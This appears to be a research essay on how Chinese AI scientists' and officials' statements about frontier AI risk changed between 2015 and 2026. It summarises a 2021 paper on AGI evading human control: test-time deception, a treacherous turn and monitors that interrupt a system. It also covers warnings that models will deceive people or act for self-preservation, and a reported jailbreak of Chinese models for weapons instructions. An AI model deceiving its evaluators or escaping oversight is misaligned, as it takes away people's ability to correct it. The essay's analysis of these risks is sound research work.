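His proposal addressed a real shortage. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who was trying to make advanced AI systems more interpretable, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30 per cent of his time on safety research, partly because he couldn't get enough funding for it.

### Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Hongjiang and Zhu Song-Chun

Zhang Ya-Qin, the former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University, made a similar proposal at the same time as Lee, calling for 10 per cent of capital to go to safety. In 2023 he compared AI to nuclear technology, and said that if people had had the choice, it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium. That October he convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in England with Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists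 from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

Zhang Yaqin has continued to warn about AI risks. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item from Tsinghua AIR, the institute he founded, describes the fifth dialogue, held in London that April. The participants warned that within a year, groups with limited technical skill might gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states have had.

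Zhang's first known statements on frontier AI risk date from 2023. There is no known record of him dismissing such fears while he ran Baidu, and he may never have addressed the question then, so the available evidence doesn't show that he reversed his view.

There is even less evidence about Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist and technology executive who used to chair BAAI. He is listed as a signatory on the website *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. On a panel published in English by ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology, he raised safety and security as a problem for both open and closed models. Neither source gives his opinion before 2020, so they can't show whether it changed.

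Zhu Song-Chun's early view is on record in the 2017 essay that mocked doomsday forecasts, but there is no later warning from him on record. He has since returned to China and heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In January 2025 he gave an interview there, which Georgetown's research centre CSET translated and summarised in *Song-Chun Zhu*. He described the race to general AI as a struggle over confidence and over who controls the story. In his opinion, Americans had persuaded everyone that only enormous amounts of data, computing power and chips could produce general AI, which drew capital to the United States and discouraged everyone else. He wanted China to explore several routes at once, including models of human cognition and learning from "small data".

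Much of this would have fitted into the 2017 essay. Zhu admired the crow because it learned from few examples with a tiny brain, and he was already annoyed that a story told by famous foreigners had captured public attention. Because he thinks large language models are at best one road to general AI, he may also find ChatGPT less alarming than his colleagues do. The summary of the interview contains no warning about loss of control, but this is only one interview, about China's competitive strategy, and he may well have discussed the risks elsewhere.

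### The 2021 paper

In June 2021, Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and five other researchers published "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence" in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. It is the most important Chinese text on AI risk from the period between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

The academy funded the work through a consulting project on the safety/security and independent control (自主可控) of new-generation AI. Independent control normally means that China doesn't rely on foreign technology, but this project also helped fund a paper about machines escaping human control. In practice, then, one project can support work on both meanings of "controllable".

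The project number begins with 2019, which suggests that the academy commissioned the work before OpenAI announced GPT-3. None of the paper's 23 references is about GPT-3 or any other large language model. The researchers discuss image-recognition networks, deepfakes and neurocomputers, which imitate biological neurons and which Huang had long promoted. GPT-3 may have made readers more receptive to the paper, but it does not appear to have influenced the argument.

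In their introduction, Gao and Huang's group write that Chinese academics and companies were paying more attention to developing AI than to the need for AGI safety, and that China lagged behind the international frontier in AGI safety research. This is first-hand evidence from two leading scientists that the subject was still marginal in 2021.

A 2021 summary of a disagreement among Chinese scientists cites a reply to Zhou Zhihua's warning against strong AI. Zhou's essay appeared in the January 2018 issue of the China Computer Federation's magazine, and Huang answered in the February issue with a piece whose title means roughly "I, too, discuss strong AI". According to the summary, Huang held that humanity can't remain satisfied with weak AI and that the evolution of intelligence "cannot be halted".

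#### Three sources of risk

The first source of risk in the paper is that people can't interpret the models. If a medical system diagnoses a patient and nobody knows which factors it considered, doctors can only judge its reliability from statistics and can't tell whether something irrelevant affected the diagnosis.

Unreliable algorithms and hardware are another source of risk. The researchers mention a European rocket that failed because a number was too long for its hardware to store, and a Wall Street crash caused by a wrong assumption in trading software. They expect hackers to attack AGI too once many people use it.

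The last source is what they call the uncontrollability of consciousness. People can control the first version of an AGI well, but the AGI can then design the rules for its own development, perhaps much more efficiently than its makers could. Each improvement makes the next one easier, until the system far surpasses human understanding. Once it also becomes conscious, nobody can be sure it will keep obeying.

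They propose judging how dangerous a system is by its abilities, motives and behaviour. The paper's best argument is about behaviour. They compare people and an AGI to an employer and an employee whose interests may differ. An AGI clever enough to adapt its strategy could behave well during early tests and differently later, so people can learn little about how reliable it will be by watching it in the laboratory. The same argument would apply to most safety tests that companies run on models today, to the extent that a model can detect that it is being tested.

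#### Countermeasures

Some of the proposed countermeasures apply at the research stage. Scientists would use mathematics and brain science to work out why deep learning succeeds, and industry would standardise its models, training methods, data and safety guarantees.

The most concrete proposal concerns an AGI with one network that holds its values and another that chooses its actions. The researchers think the value network would be too complex to constrain directly, so they suggest adding explicit rules to the action network to rule out wrong behaviour at each step. A separate monitor would follow the system's conduct over time and interrupt it when it departed from acceptable values. The weakness is that somebody has to write the rules and recognise a departure, and both become harder as the system becomes cleverer than its supervisors.

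For the stage when AGI is in use, the paper recommends fixing design errors, checking components from outside suppliers, cooperating internationally and training more specialists. It also recommends giving the machine good motives in advance, and here it depends heavily on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. All four of its methods come from that book:

| Method | What designers would do | Difficulty that the researchers mention |
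|---|---|---|
| Direct specification | Write down rules, or the results the AI should bring about | Nobody can define "harm" or "human" precisely, and an AI told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles |
| Domesticity | Give the AI modest ambitions so that it limits its own behaviour | None |
| Augmentation | Start with an agent whose motives are acceptable and make it more intelligent | The motives may not survive the improvement |
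| Indirect normativity | Specify a procedure by which the AI works out its own standards | None |

The phrase "treacherous turn" also comes from Bostrom, who used it for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win. The Chinese paper's most quoted sentence, that an intelligence explosion will "inevitably be catastrophic" by default, resembles a chapter of his book, but it states firmly what the chapter title poses as a question, whether the default outcome is doom. In the conclusion, the researchers call for humanity to design a controlled intelligence explosion, so they were not asking anyone to give up on AGI.

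Sheehan seems right that these arguments were not especially novel and that the paper mattered because of Gao's influence. The paper shows that by 2021 two of China's leading AI scientists had read the best-known Western case for worrying about superintelligence and were willing to repeat its main conclusion under their own names.

#### Where the argument gets confused

Karson Elmgren, one of the researchers who traced the origins of China's AI safety institute, thinks the paper raises sensible concerns but is muddled in places and rather meandering overall. He says in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* that the paper's three sources of risk roughly match categories Western researchers were already using, and that its ideas about monitoring resemble later work on controlling AI systems that people don't trust.

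One of his examples is meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Gao and Huang's group says basing AGI on it will make models easier to interpret. Elmgren guesses they meant that one shared mechanism would be easier to study than many separate ones. He replies that such a mechanism could be more abstract and therefore harder to understand, and that nobody is close to interpreting any significant mechanism in these networks.

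The meaning of "consciousness" also changes. In the passage on meta-learning, it is something researchers should develop, apparently the mental structure that lets people learn from a few examples. Elsewhere it is what causes an AGI to slip out of control. The term "strong AI" has long had the same problem, and the confusion could lead a reader to conclude that a machine without consciousness is safe.

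Elmgren also criticises the inconsistent passage on using evolutionary algorithms to give machines human values. The researchers' sources help to explain the inconsistency. The passage draws on a chapter in which Bostrom considers several ways of giving a machine values, mostly to show what is wrong with each. Summarising that chapter in a few sentences can easily turn an option Bostrom criticises into a recommendation. The researchers then say that the human way of acquiring values could be reproduced only by emulating a whole brain. They cite Huang's 2015 article on the superbrain, thereby presenting his old research programme as a safety measure.

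Elmgren does not mention another contradiction. The conclusion says AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, but the section on research says it should learn how to learn.

### Gao Wen's distant danger

Gao returned to the subject on November 15, 2023, in the Study Times, the newspaper of the school that trains Communist Party officials. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5*, he wrote that people should take precautions against losing control of AI so that it doesn't enslave or manipulate them. He was telling officials to prepare for something that Tan Tieniu had told legislators in a 2018 lecture not to expect soon. Gao didn't contradict Tan, because he gave no date.

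Only one of Gao's six recommendations was about laws and ethics to keep AI safe and controllable. The others included a higher place for AI in national strategy, better infrastructure and more talent.

Sheehan reports that Gao described AGI as a distant possibility at WAIC in July 2024. Gao also discussed AGI risks at the conference. His remark is consistent with everything he had written before. The 2021 paper's sentence about catastrophe begins with "if", and the paper gives no date for AGI. He seems to have believed since 2021 that an intelligence explosion would be terrible but isn't close. He and Yao disagreed in 2024 about how urgently to act, and a government adviser who thinks AGI is far off has a reason to put research on today's systems first.

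Gao's views before 2021 are unknown. He briefed the Politburo on AI in 2018, but no detailed account of the briefing is public.

### Huang Tiejun's spear and shield

Huang has the longest record of the nine. His statements began with the hopeful article of 2015, followed by the reply to Zhou in 2018, the paper of 2021 and the speech on control at BAAI in June 2023. That year he also signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking developers to pause work on models larger than GPT-4 for six months.

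In 2018 he had argued that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence, so signing was the closest he came to contradicting himself. But a six-month pause is much less than a halt. He hadn't dismissed the danger before, since he wondered in 2015 whether people would meet angels or devils, so the change was in his urgency and emphasis.

Huang's forecast of AGI in about 2045 did not change. Elmgren reports that in 2024 he still said AI would take 20 years to be able to do anything people can do, orders of magnitude faster, and asked what would then be left for people to do. His growing alarm therefore can't be due to shorter timelines, a common reason for growing alarm in the West.

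He has also distinguished technological dangers that are sudden and frighten everyone at once, like the first atomic bomb, from those that build up slowly and are hard to measure, like pollution from chemical fertiliser. He puts the flood of poor text from language models in the second group. That problem is quite different from the dangers of superintelligence, and pausing the training of larger models would do little about it.

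In a mid-2025 interview, Huang claimed that OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5 because of the open letter. Elmgren finds this implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime, including o1, the first model to reason at length before answering. There were also signs that OpenAI was saving the GPT-5 name for a sufficiently impressive model.

In the same interview Huang said that people should respond to the risks by speeding up defences rather than slowing down AI. Asked whether it was contradictory to push for both capability and safety, he said that one shouldn't blunt a spear for fear it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. (The Chinese word for "contradiction", 矛盾, consists of the characters for spear and shield.) He didn't withdraw his support for the pause. The two positions are compatible if a pause would give defences time to catch up, but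 he doesn't seem to have made that argument.

The bigger difficulty is whether anyone is developing defences against AI risks. Huang has called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, but doubted that it would happen. Elmgren points out that BAAI itself has produced little safety research, which doesn't match Huang's call. Huang has also kept much of his old optimism. He has described AGI's core mission as guarding and expanding human civilisation, with machines going into space while people watch over the Earth.

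### Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen

Andrew Yao first raised AI safety in talks from about 2020, and Sheehan says his remarks became more frequent and urgent in 2023. In 2025, after joining the leadership of the coalition that serves as China's AI safety institute, he warned that sufficiently intelligent large models "will deceive people" and drew attention to existential risks, according to MIRI. Yao certainly spoke about the subject more often, but Sheehan doesn't quote the early talks, so it is harder to say how much Yao's opinion changed between 2020 and 2023. Nothing is known of his views in 2016.

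Zhou Bowen's public statements on safety date mainly from WAIC in July 2024, his first public appearance as director of Shanghai AI Lab. Like Yao, he argued for quickly moving research effort towards safety.

Zhou's main idea, which he calls the AI-45° Law, is that a system's safety should grow at the same rate as its capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Elmgren notes that METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, had published a similar graph shortly before. The idea works well as a slogan, but safety and capability have no common unit, which a law would need.

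The paper that proposes the law also sorts safety techniques into a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", modelled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. At the lowest level, developers train a model to behave roughly as they want. At the next level, they can intervene in the system to control it more precisely. At the highest level, the system reflects on its own actions and keeps improving its understanding of what people value.

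Elmgren doubts some of the ladder's sorting. Machine unlearning, which removes unwanted knowledge or behaviour from a model, is a level below training on human feedback, although the two often work in similar ways. He adds that some items are research goals rather than techniques anyone can apply, and that it is unclear how well any of them would work against a system as capable as a human.

More recently, Zhou has talked of moving from making AI safe to making safe AI, by building safety in from the start. Elmgren looked at SafeWork-R1, the main model from this programme, and found that its training process was not obviously different from the usual one for leading language models.

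Zhou runs one of the most active groups in Chinese safety research, but its work began before he took a public interest in safety, and may have shaped that interest as much as he shaped the research. Concordia AI describes two of the group's papers from November 2023. In one, researchers tested 14 models and found that they did much better on open-ended safety questions than on multiple-choice ones. They called this "fake alignment" and took it as a sign that the models had memorised safe answers without understanding them. In the other, they built a test of how well Chinese-language models follow human values, and the best of 12 models scored only 63 per cent.

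### Zhang Bo and the machines already out of control

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, has criticised existing AI systems for years. The 2021 paper cites his 2018 article for the view that the basic methods of AI are flawed and that true AI is still very far off.

He divides the field into three generations. Early expert systems followed written rules and were rigid. Machine learning from data replaced them, but people can't fully control or explain it, and it fails in unexpected conditions. A third generation should combine knowledge with data and solve these problems. Even then, he expects a tension, because a machine needs some freedom to become intelligent and so can't completely obey.

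In a speech at the Wuzhen internet conference in 2022, Zhang said that people had already lost control of robots while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He said this surprised everyone, because they had expected it only once robots were about as intelligent as humans. He was talking about neural networks whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict. He dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons, but said deepfake fraud was already a serious danger.

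Zhang connected present and future risks in an unusual way. Most of the scientists who dismissed catastrophe before 2020 argued that current systems were too weak to worry about. Zhang agreed that they were weak, but worried that people couldn't control even these systems.

He has also warned about superintelligence, saying that if AI developed "subjective consciousness", the consequences could be catastrophic and people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. In December 2023 he was a guest at the frontier safety forum that Concordia AI chaired. But in 2022 he put present dangers first, and there is no sign that he has changed that order. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress their faults.

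### The cases side by side

| Expert | Before 2020 | Since 2020 | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai-Fu Lee | 2017: extinction talk has no basis in engineering | November 2023: a fifth of researchers should work on safety | Partial reversal | Lee; Sixth Tone |
| Huang Tiejun | 2015: hopeful about a superbrain; 2018: intelligence can't be halted | 2021: paper on AGI risks; 2023: supports a pause; 2025: prefers faster defences | Greater urgency | *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*; the 2021 paper |
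| Andrew Yao | No known statement | About 2020: first remarks; 2023: more frequent; 2025: models will deceive people | Greater urgency | Sheehan; MIRI |
| Gao Wen | No known statement on the risk | 2021: paper on AGI risks; 2023: prevent loss of control; 2024: AGI is distant | First public statement in 2021, then steady | Concordia AI; Sheehan |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | No known statement | 2023: a tenth of capital for safety | First known public statement | Sixth Tone |
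| Zhang Hongjiang | No known statement | Signs a joint statement | First known public statement | *International Dialogues on AI Safety* |
| Zhou Bowen | By January 2019: lists technical obstacles to AGI | July 2024: calls for more safety research | First public statement | Tse; Sheehan |
| Zhang Bo | 2018: methods are flawed and true AI is far off | 2022: control of simple systems already lost | No clear change | The 2021 paper; *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* |
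| Zhu Song-Chun | 2017: mocks doomsday forecasts | January 2025: wants other routes to general AI | None found | Zhu's essay; CSET |

Four of the nine experts have no known opinion on the risk from before 2020, so it is impossible to say how many changed their minds. Zhang Ya-Qin is one of the four. His first known statement would count as a reversal if an earlier interview showed him dismissing Hawking's warnings about AI, but as a sign of greater urgency if it showed him agreeing with them.

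### The reasons they gave

Few of the experts have explained in their own words why their statements changed. Lee, whose change most needs explaining, doesn't appear to have done so in the remarks Sixth Tone reports.

Others most often mention ChatGPT as the reason. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI dates the rise in discussion to 2023, after ChatGPT's release, though she was describing the field from outside. An unsigned text on large models from Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, Tsinghua AIR, comes closer to an expert's own account. It describes ChatGPT as the first intelligent system to pass the Turing test (Alan Turing's proposal that a machine counts as intelligent if people can't tell its conversation from a human's) and says that it showed the way to AGI, which might still take ten or even twenty years. In 2017 Lee had said that no path to general AI was known. Someone who came to believe in 2023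 that there was a path would have had good reason to reconsider.

That year Huang also said that language models already had more general knowledge than any one person. He found it frightening that AI learns almost everything and runs thousands of times faster than people. The letter he signed used GPT-4 as its threshold, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 persuaded him, because he had helped write about catastrophe two years before the model came out.

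Foreign influence is easy to see in the texts. The 2021 paper uses Bostrom's methods, and the graph behind Zhou's law resembles METR's. But contact with foreign colleagues is a weaker explanation for when the experts' statements changed. Yao spent thirty years at American universities before he returned to China in 2004, and Zhou worked for IBM in the United States for more than a decade. A series of meetings specifically on frontier AI risk began in 2023, but Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped to call them, so they were probably already worried.

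Elmgren also suspects that some experts may comment on AI safety largely to join what looks like a global class of farsighted scientists. He considers this more likely the more recent and less substantial their involvement is. By that standard, the suspicion hardly applies to Huang, who was writing about superhuman machines when doing so brought little prestige, but it is hard to rule out for experts whose only known involvement is a signature.

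## How far the change reached, and what public statements prove

Famous scientists can change what they say in public without the rest of their profession following. Joint letters, research papers and official documents give some idea of how far concern about frontier AI risk had spread in China by 2026, although none measures belief directly.

### The same names on several letters

Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi, who had both written about superintelligence before 2020, signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. In May, Zeng also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Singer and colleagues write that leading Chinese academics and industry figures were among the signatories. The statement was easy to sign because it contains no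 date, probability or remedy.

The first International Dialogue on AI Safety, held at Ditchley Park in England that October, produced a more demanding statement. CHAI lists 19 signatories, four of whom worked at institutions in China. They asked governments to make developers register any model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies. They also wanted "red lines", behaviours that would require people to shut down a system and all its copies immediately. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

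In the English version, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Where the English has "may", the Chinese version has 将, which normally means "will". The difference may be a translator's carelessness, but evidently nobody softened the claim for Chinese readers.

Andrew Yao and Xue Lan also coauthored "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", which first circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Participants in a second dialogue, held in Beijing in early 2024, agreed on five red lines: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, helping to develop weapons, cyberattacks and deception. This time two people from large Chinese AI developers signed, although Concordia AI notes that Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, did so in a personal capacity.

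| Text | Signatories or coauthors in China include |
|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Zeng Yi |
| Ditchley statement, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Hongjiang, Zeng Yi |
| Paper on extreme risks, 2023–2024 | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan |
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Hongjiang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, Li Hang |

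The sixteen names in the table belong to only nine people. The full lists are longer, but even Concordia, which is sympathetic to the dialogues, describes the Chinese experts who agreed on the red lines as a "small but influential" group. Their standing makes the letters politically important, but the letters are poor evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks, since the same people could sign a new one every year without any colleagues joining them.

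In July 2025 another meeting in the dialogues, held in Shanghai, produced a statement known as the Shanghai Consensus. Concordia AI covered it in its report on that year's WAIC, which Premier Li Qiang opened.

### What a paper count counts

Concordia's 2024 report comes closer to measuring what ordinary researchers were doing. Concordia collected preprints and papers on frontier AI safety released between April 2023 and May 2024 with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It found an average of 6 a month in the first seven months and nearly 15 a month in the next six, or roughly 130 in all.

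The collection included only work on large models and on AI models for scientific research. This kept it well defined but left out many safety papers about smaller models. A researcher who had spent years defending image classifiers against hostile inputs would therefore first be counted when they tried the same attacks on a large model, even if their views had not changed. A group from Tsinghua University and the company RealAI did roughly this kind of work when it tested Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V with manipulated images.

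The count also doesn't measure safety's share of all Chinese work on large models. That work was probably growing fast in the same months, so safety's share may have risen, stayed level or fallen.

Alignment was the most common subject, but Concordia's definition of it includes making AI's actions beneficial to society, which could cover teaching a chatbot to be polite. Some of the tests Chinese researchers built are better evidence of concern about catastrophe. OpenEval, from Tianjin University, checks models for power-seeking, self-awareness and cooperation with other AI systems. SALAD-Bench, from Shanghai AI Lab, includes more than 200 questions on topics such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. People who write a test for power-seeking have usually thought about loss of control, though they can borrow the category from a foreign test.

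Concordia also counted research groups. It called a group "key" if one of its members was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified. The previous list, from October 2023, had thirteen but used a much lower threshold. Concordia removed five, merged two and added four, so about a third of the groups were new to the list after seven months. In eight of the eleven, a leading safety author had won or been nominated for a major conference prize or ranked in the top 2 per cent of the field by citations, so established researchers, not just students, were evidently doing this work.

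These figures are more than two years old. Concordia AI released a new edition of its report in July 2026.

Chinese companies, however, have published few safety results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports a review by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine had a result published at or before launch. The total includes models released before ChatGPT, and companies may have run tests they didn't publish. There is also no comparable figure for American developers. But SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and the older models in the total don't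 affect that finding.

### From Bletchley to Xi's speech

The Chinese government first signed a statement on catastrophic AI risk in November 2023, when it joined the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not. Wu Zhaohui, then a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the summit about keeping AI under human control.

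In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang said at Davos that there were red lines AI must not cross. The Ditchley signatories had used the same expression three months earlier. Li may have got it from them, but "red line" is so common in Chinese politics that he could have used it without their influence.

Regulators were more cautious. In February 2024 TC260, the information-security standards committee, issued a standard telling providers of generative AI to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The standard set no test for these abilities, though it requires developers to check the content of at least 4,000 training-data samples and find 96 per cent of them acceptable.

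That July the Third Plenum, a meeting at which the Party leadership sets economic and social policy for the next five years, promised an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The plenum's decision lists this system alongside measures on pandemics and cybersecurity, which suggests a concern with large-scale dangers, but the official guide to the decision mentions employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. An official from Jiangsu province then published a call in the People's Daily for research on "frontier safety technology" and on controlling large general-purpose models. The promise was vague enough to support either a narrow focus on large-scale dangers or a broader set of concerns, and the leadership may have preferred it that way.

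The China AI Safety and Development Association followed in February 2025. In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest describe it as a coalition of eminent people with no staff or budget of its own. Some members, such as Shanghai AI Lab, test models themselves, but the association mainly represents China in discussions abroad.

The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Xi Jinping called for similar measures in his 2026 speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) and added the phrase "loss of control". In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. He had used it in January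 at a Politburo session on future technologies in general.

Arcesati doubts that the phrase proves Chinese leaders share the worries of foreign alignment researchers. A day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay in which human control seemed to have a broader meaning that included preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. Losing one's judgement by relying on a chatbot is a real danger, but it is very different from being unable to switch a machine off.

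Official documents have nevertheless become much more specific about frontier AI risk. In March 2026, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab chaired the first meeting of a new working group on AI safety standards and urged its members to anticipate frontier risks. One of his deputies came from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to *AI Safety in China*. By September, the risks listed in China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework included models deceiving their evaluators, hiding their abilities or acquiring permissions without authorisation.

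SemiAnalysis points out that the framework imposes no mandatory duties tied to what a model can do. Between early 2024 and late 2026, officials described loss of control in increasing detail, while binding rules still dealt mainly with applications and their effects on users. But Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what developers can publish.

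### A medium-to-low priority

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, was less alarmed in its November 2025 report on AI safety. It set priorities by how severe a harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology behind it is. CAICT rated loss of control over AGI "medium-low" because it considered this extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. It ranked leaks of personal data by chatbots higher.

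The reasoning resembles Tan Tieniu's in 2018. But Tan had called robot rule a public misconception, and putting it near the bottom of an official list of risks means taking it more seriously than that. CAICT also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation, though its method still seems to let a low probability offset a very high severity.

CAICT put more effort into dangers it could measure. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Chinese companies and found that people without expertise got working attack code in about a third of attempts.

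CAICT belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association. That July, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned WAIC's international audience about AI and weapons of mass destruction. But the November report does not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, which *AI Safety in China* notes with some surprise.

Other Chinese commentators have attacked the people giving the warnings. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow frontier development. The state newspaper China Daily dismissed this as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Amodei had named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat in an earlier essay, so Chinese editors had some reason to ask whose interests a slowdown would serve.

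A person can doubt Amodei's motives, and think that Anthropic would like its competitors to stop advancing, while still believing that AI may escape human control. Schaefer argues that this is roughly China's position: officials take AI risk seriously but won't accept that Chinese progress is the problem. Xi's speech fits her reading. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), a summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts his request to keep AI "always under human control" just before a complaint about countries that overstretch the idea of national security.

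### Belief, standing or the official line

People in China who warn about AI may believe what they say. They may also want a seat at international meetings, or be saying what the leadership wants to hear. One speaker can have all of these motives, and the mix probably differs between Andrew Yao and a ministry.

Karson Elmgren makes the best-known argument that the warnings were sincere, which is that scientists gave many of them in Chinese, to Chinese audiences. Concordia's 2024 report has good examples of warnings that were not meant to impress foreign researchers. In his Study Times article and a later one for a newspaper under the Party's publicity department, Gao Wen wrote that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". Zhu Song-Chun spoke to delegates of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top political advisory body, about losing control of AGI.

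Elmgren's argument rules out only one kind of performance. Speakers may also be performing for domestic audiences, which include the officials who decide which laboratories get money, and Gao and Zhu both lead large laboratories. In the same speech as his warning, Zhu told the delegates about China's competitive advantages, and the remedy he proposed, a machine with a value system and a "heart", was what he had wanted to build since 2017. His warning may still have been sincere, since someone who had worked on a problem for years would naturally think it important, but he would also benefit if officials agreed.

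Statements that go against the speaker's interests are stronger evidence of real concern. Zhang Hongjiang was chairman of BAAI, which develops large models, when he signed the Ditchley statement in favour of compulsory registration for powerful models and their open-source copies. In her 2025 article on the new association, by contrast, Fu Ying warned of AI's dangers but defended the safety of open-source models against the doubts of Yoshua Bengio, who had convened the dialogues with Yao. Her concern may be as real as Zhang's, but her defence of open-source models also suited China, whose companies lead in them.

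The case that international standing was a motive is strongest for the institutions. The association's website is only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the Chinese order. In ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, an analyst at an Australian think tank calls WAIC a "shopfront" where China displays its products and governance ideas to foreigners. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says in DigiChina's forum that when Chinese models were behind, leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern. Now that those models are close to the frontier, she says, leaders want to show foreign audiences and markets that they share their worries. She leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

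The Foreign Ministry's English summary of the speech leaves out "loss of control", which fits poorly with the idea that Xi used the phrase mainly to please foreigners, since the summary was an obvious place to repeat it. But the official English text of the speech includes the phrase, so the ministry may have dropped it only in shortening the text.

Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* tests official claims against practice. In about five minutes, its writers got accurate instructions for making anthrax, cyanide and napalm from DeepSeek-R1 and an Alibaba model, using a simple trick that people had tried on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI closed their accounts after a single such request. The results are a good reason to doubt that Chinese regulation makes models safe, but they don't count against scientists such as Yao and Zeng, who don't control what DeepSeek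 releases.

Official messaging is a poor explanation for the early statements and for CAICT's ranking. Yao, Gao and Huang were discussing the danger before the leadership mentioned it, and a think tank repeating an agreed line would hardly have put loss of control near the bottom. It is a more plausible explanation for later statements. A professor who warned about loss of control in 2021 was taking a small risk, or at least getting no obvious political reward. The same warning after July 2026 repeats the president's own vocabulary, so it is much weaker evidence of what the professor thinks.

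Singer and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They think the experts behind the association are genuinely worried, and that the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, although their interviews and documents can't show what anyone privately believes.

### What a search for warnings will find

Several of the best-known collections of Chinese opinion contain only warnings. Wasil and Durgin first searched for the Chinese term for AGI (通用人工智能), then for terms the results led them to, such as "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐). They chose statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, and did the same for the United States. They say they weren't trying to be comprehensive or to describe debates about how plausible the risks are.

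A researcher looking for ten good quotations could find them whether 20 or 500 out of 1,000 leading Chinese experts feared a catastrophe, and the resulting articles would look the same. The method also made it very likely that Chinese and American experts would appear to agree, because it selected people who acknowledged the danger.

The collection adds Fang Binxing, a leading network security specialist, to the small group of Chinese experts who raised the danger before ChatGPT. In 2020 he warned that AI systems that harm people to defend their own "right to survive" would bring disaster.

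MIRI's *Promising Signals* and the 2026 study of Chinese articles about four alarming Western essays have the same limitation. A sceptic could instead collect the China Daily editorial, CAICT's ranking and the SemiAnalysis figures, and conclude just as confidently that China doesn't care about frontier AI risk.

A better study would choose the experts first, for example every computer scientist in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and then record what each had said about the risk, counting those who dismissed it and those who said nothing. The 2021 questionnaire by Zeng Yi and Sun Kang came closer to this because it included an answer for people who weren't worried.

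### Converts and newcomers

None of the nine signatories in the table is known to have dismissed the danger before 2020, and six have no known opinion from that time. None of them is therefore known to have changed their mind, even though the joint statements look like the most striking sign that Chinese opinion shifted.

People who changed their minds are easier to find outside the table. Kai-Fu Lee and Zhu both did so in part. Zhu once mocked predictions of doom and later raised loss of control with the political advisers, though his tone changed more than his research did.

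The growth in papers is probably due more to newcomers, both students and established researchers who moved to large models when much of the field did. Their earlier opinions on AI risk are mostly unknown, and many would have had no reason to form any in 2018.

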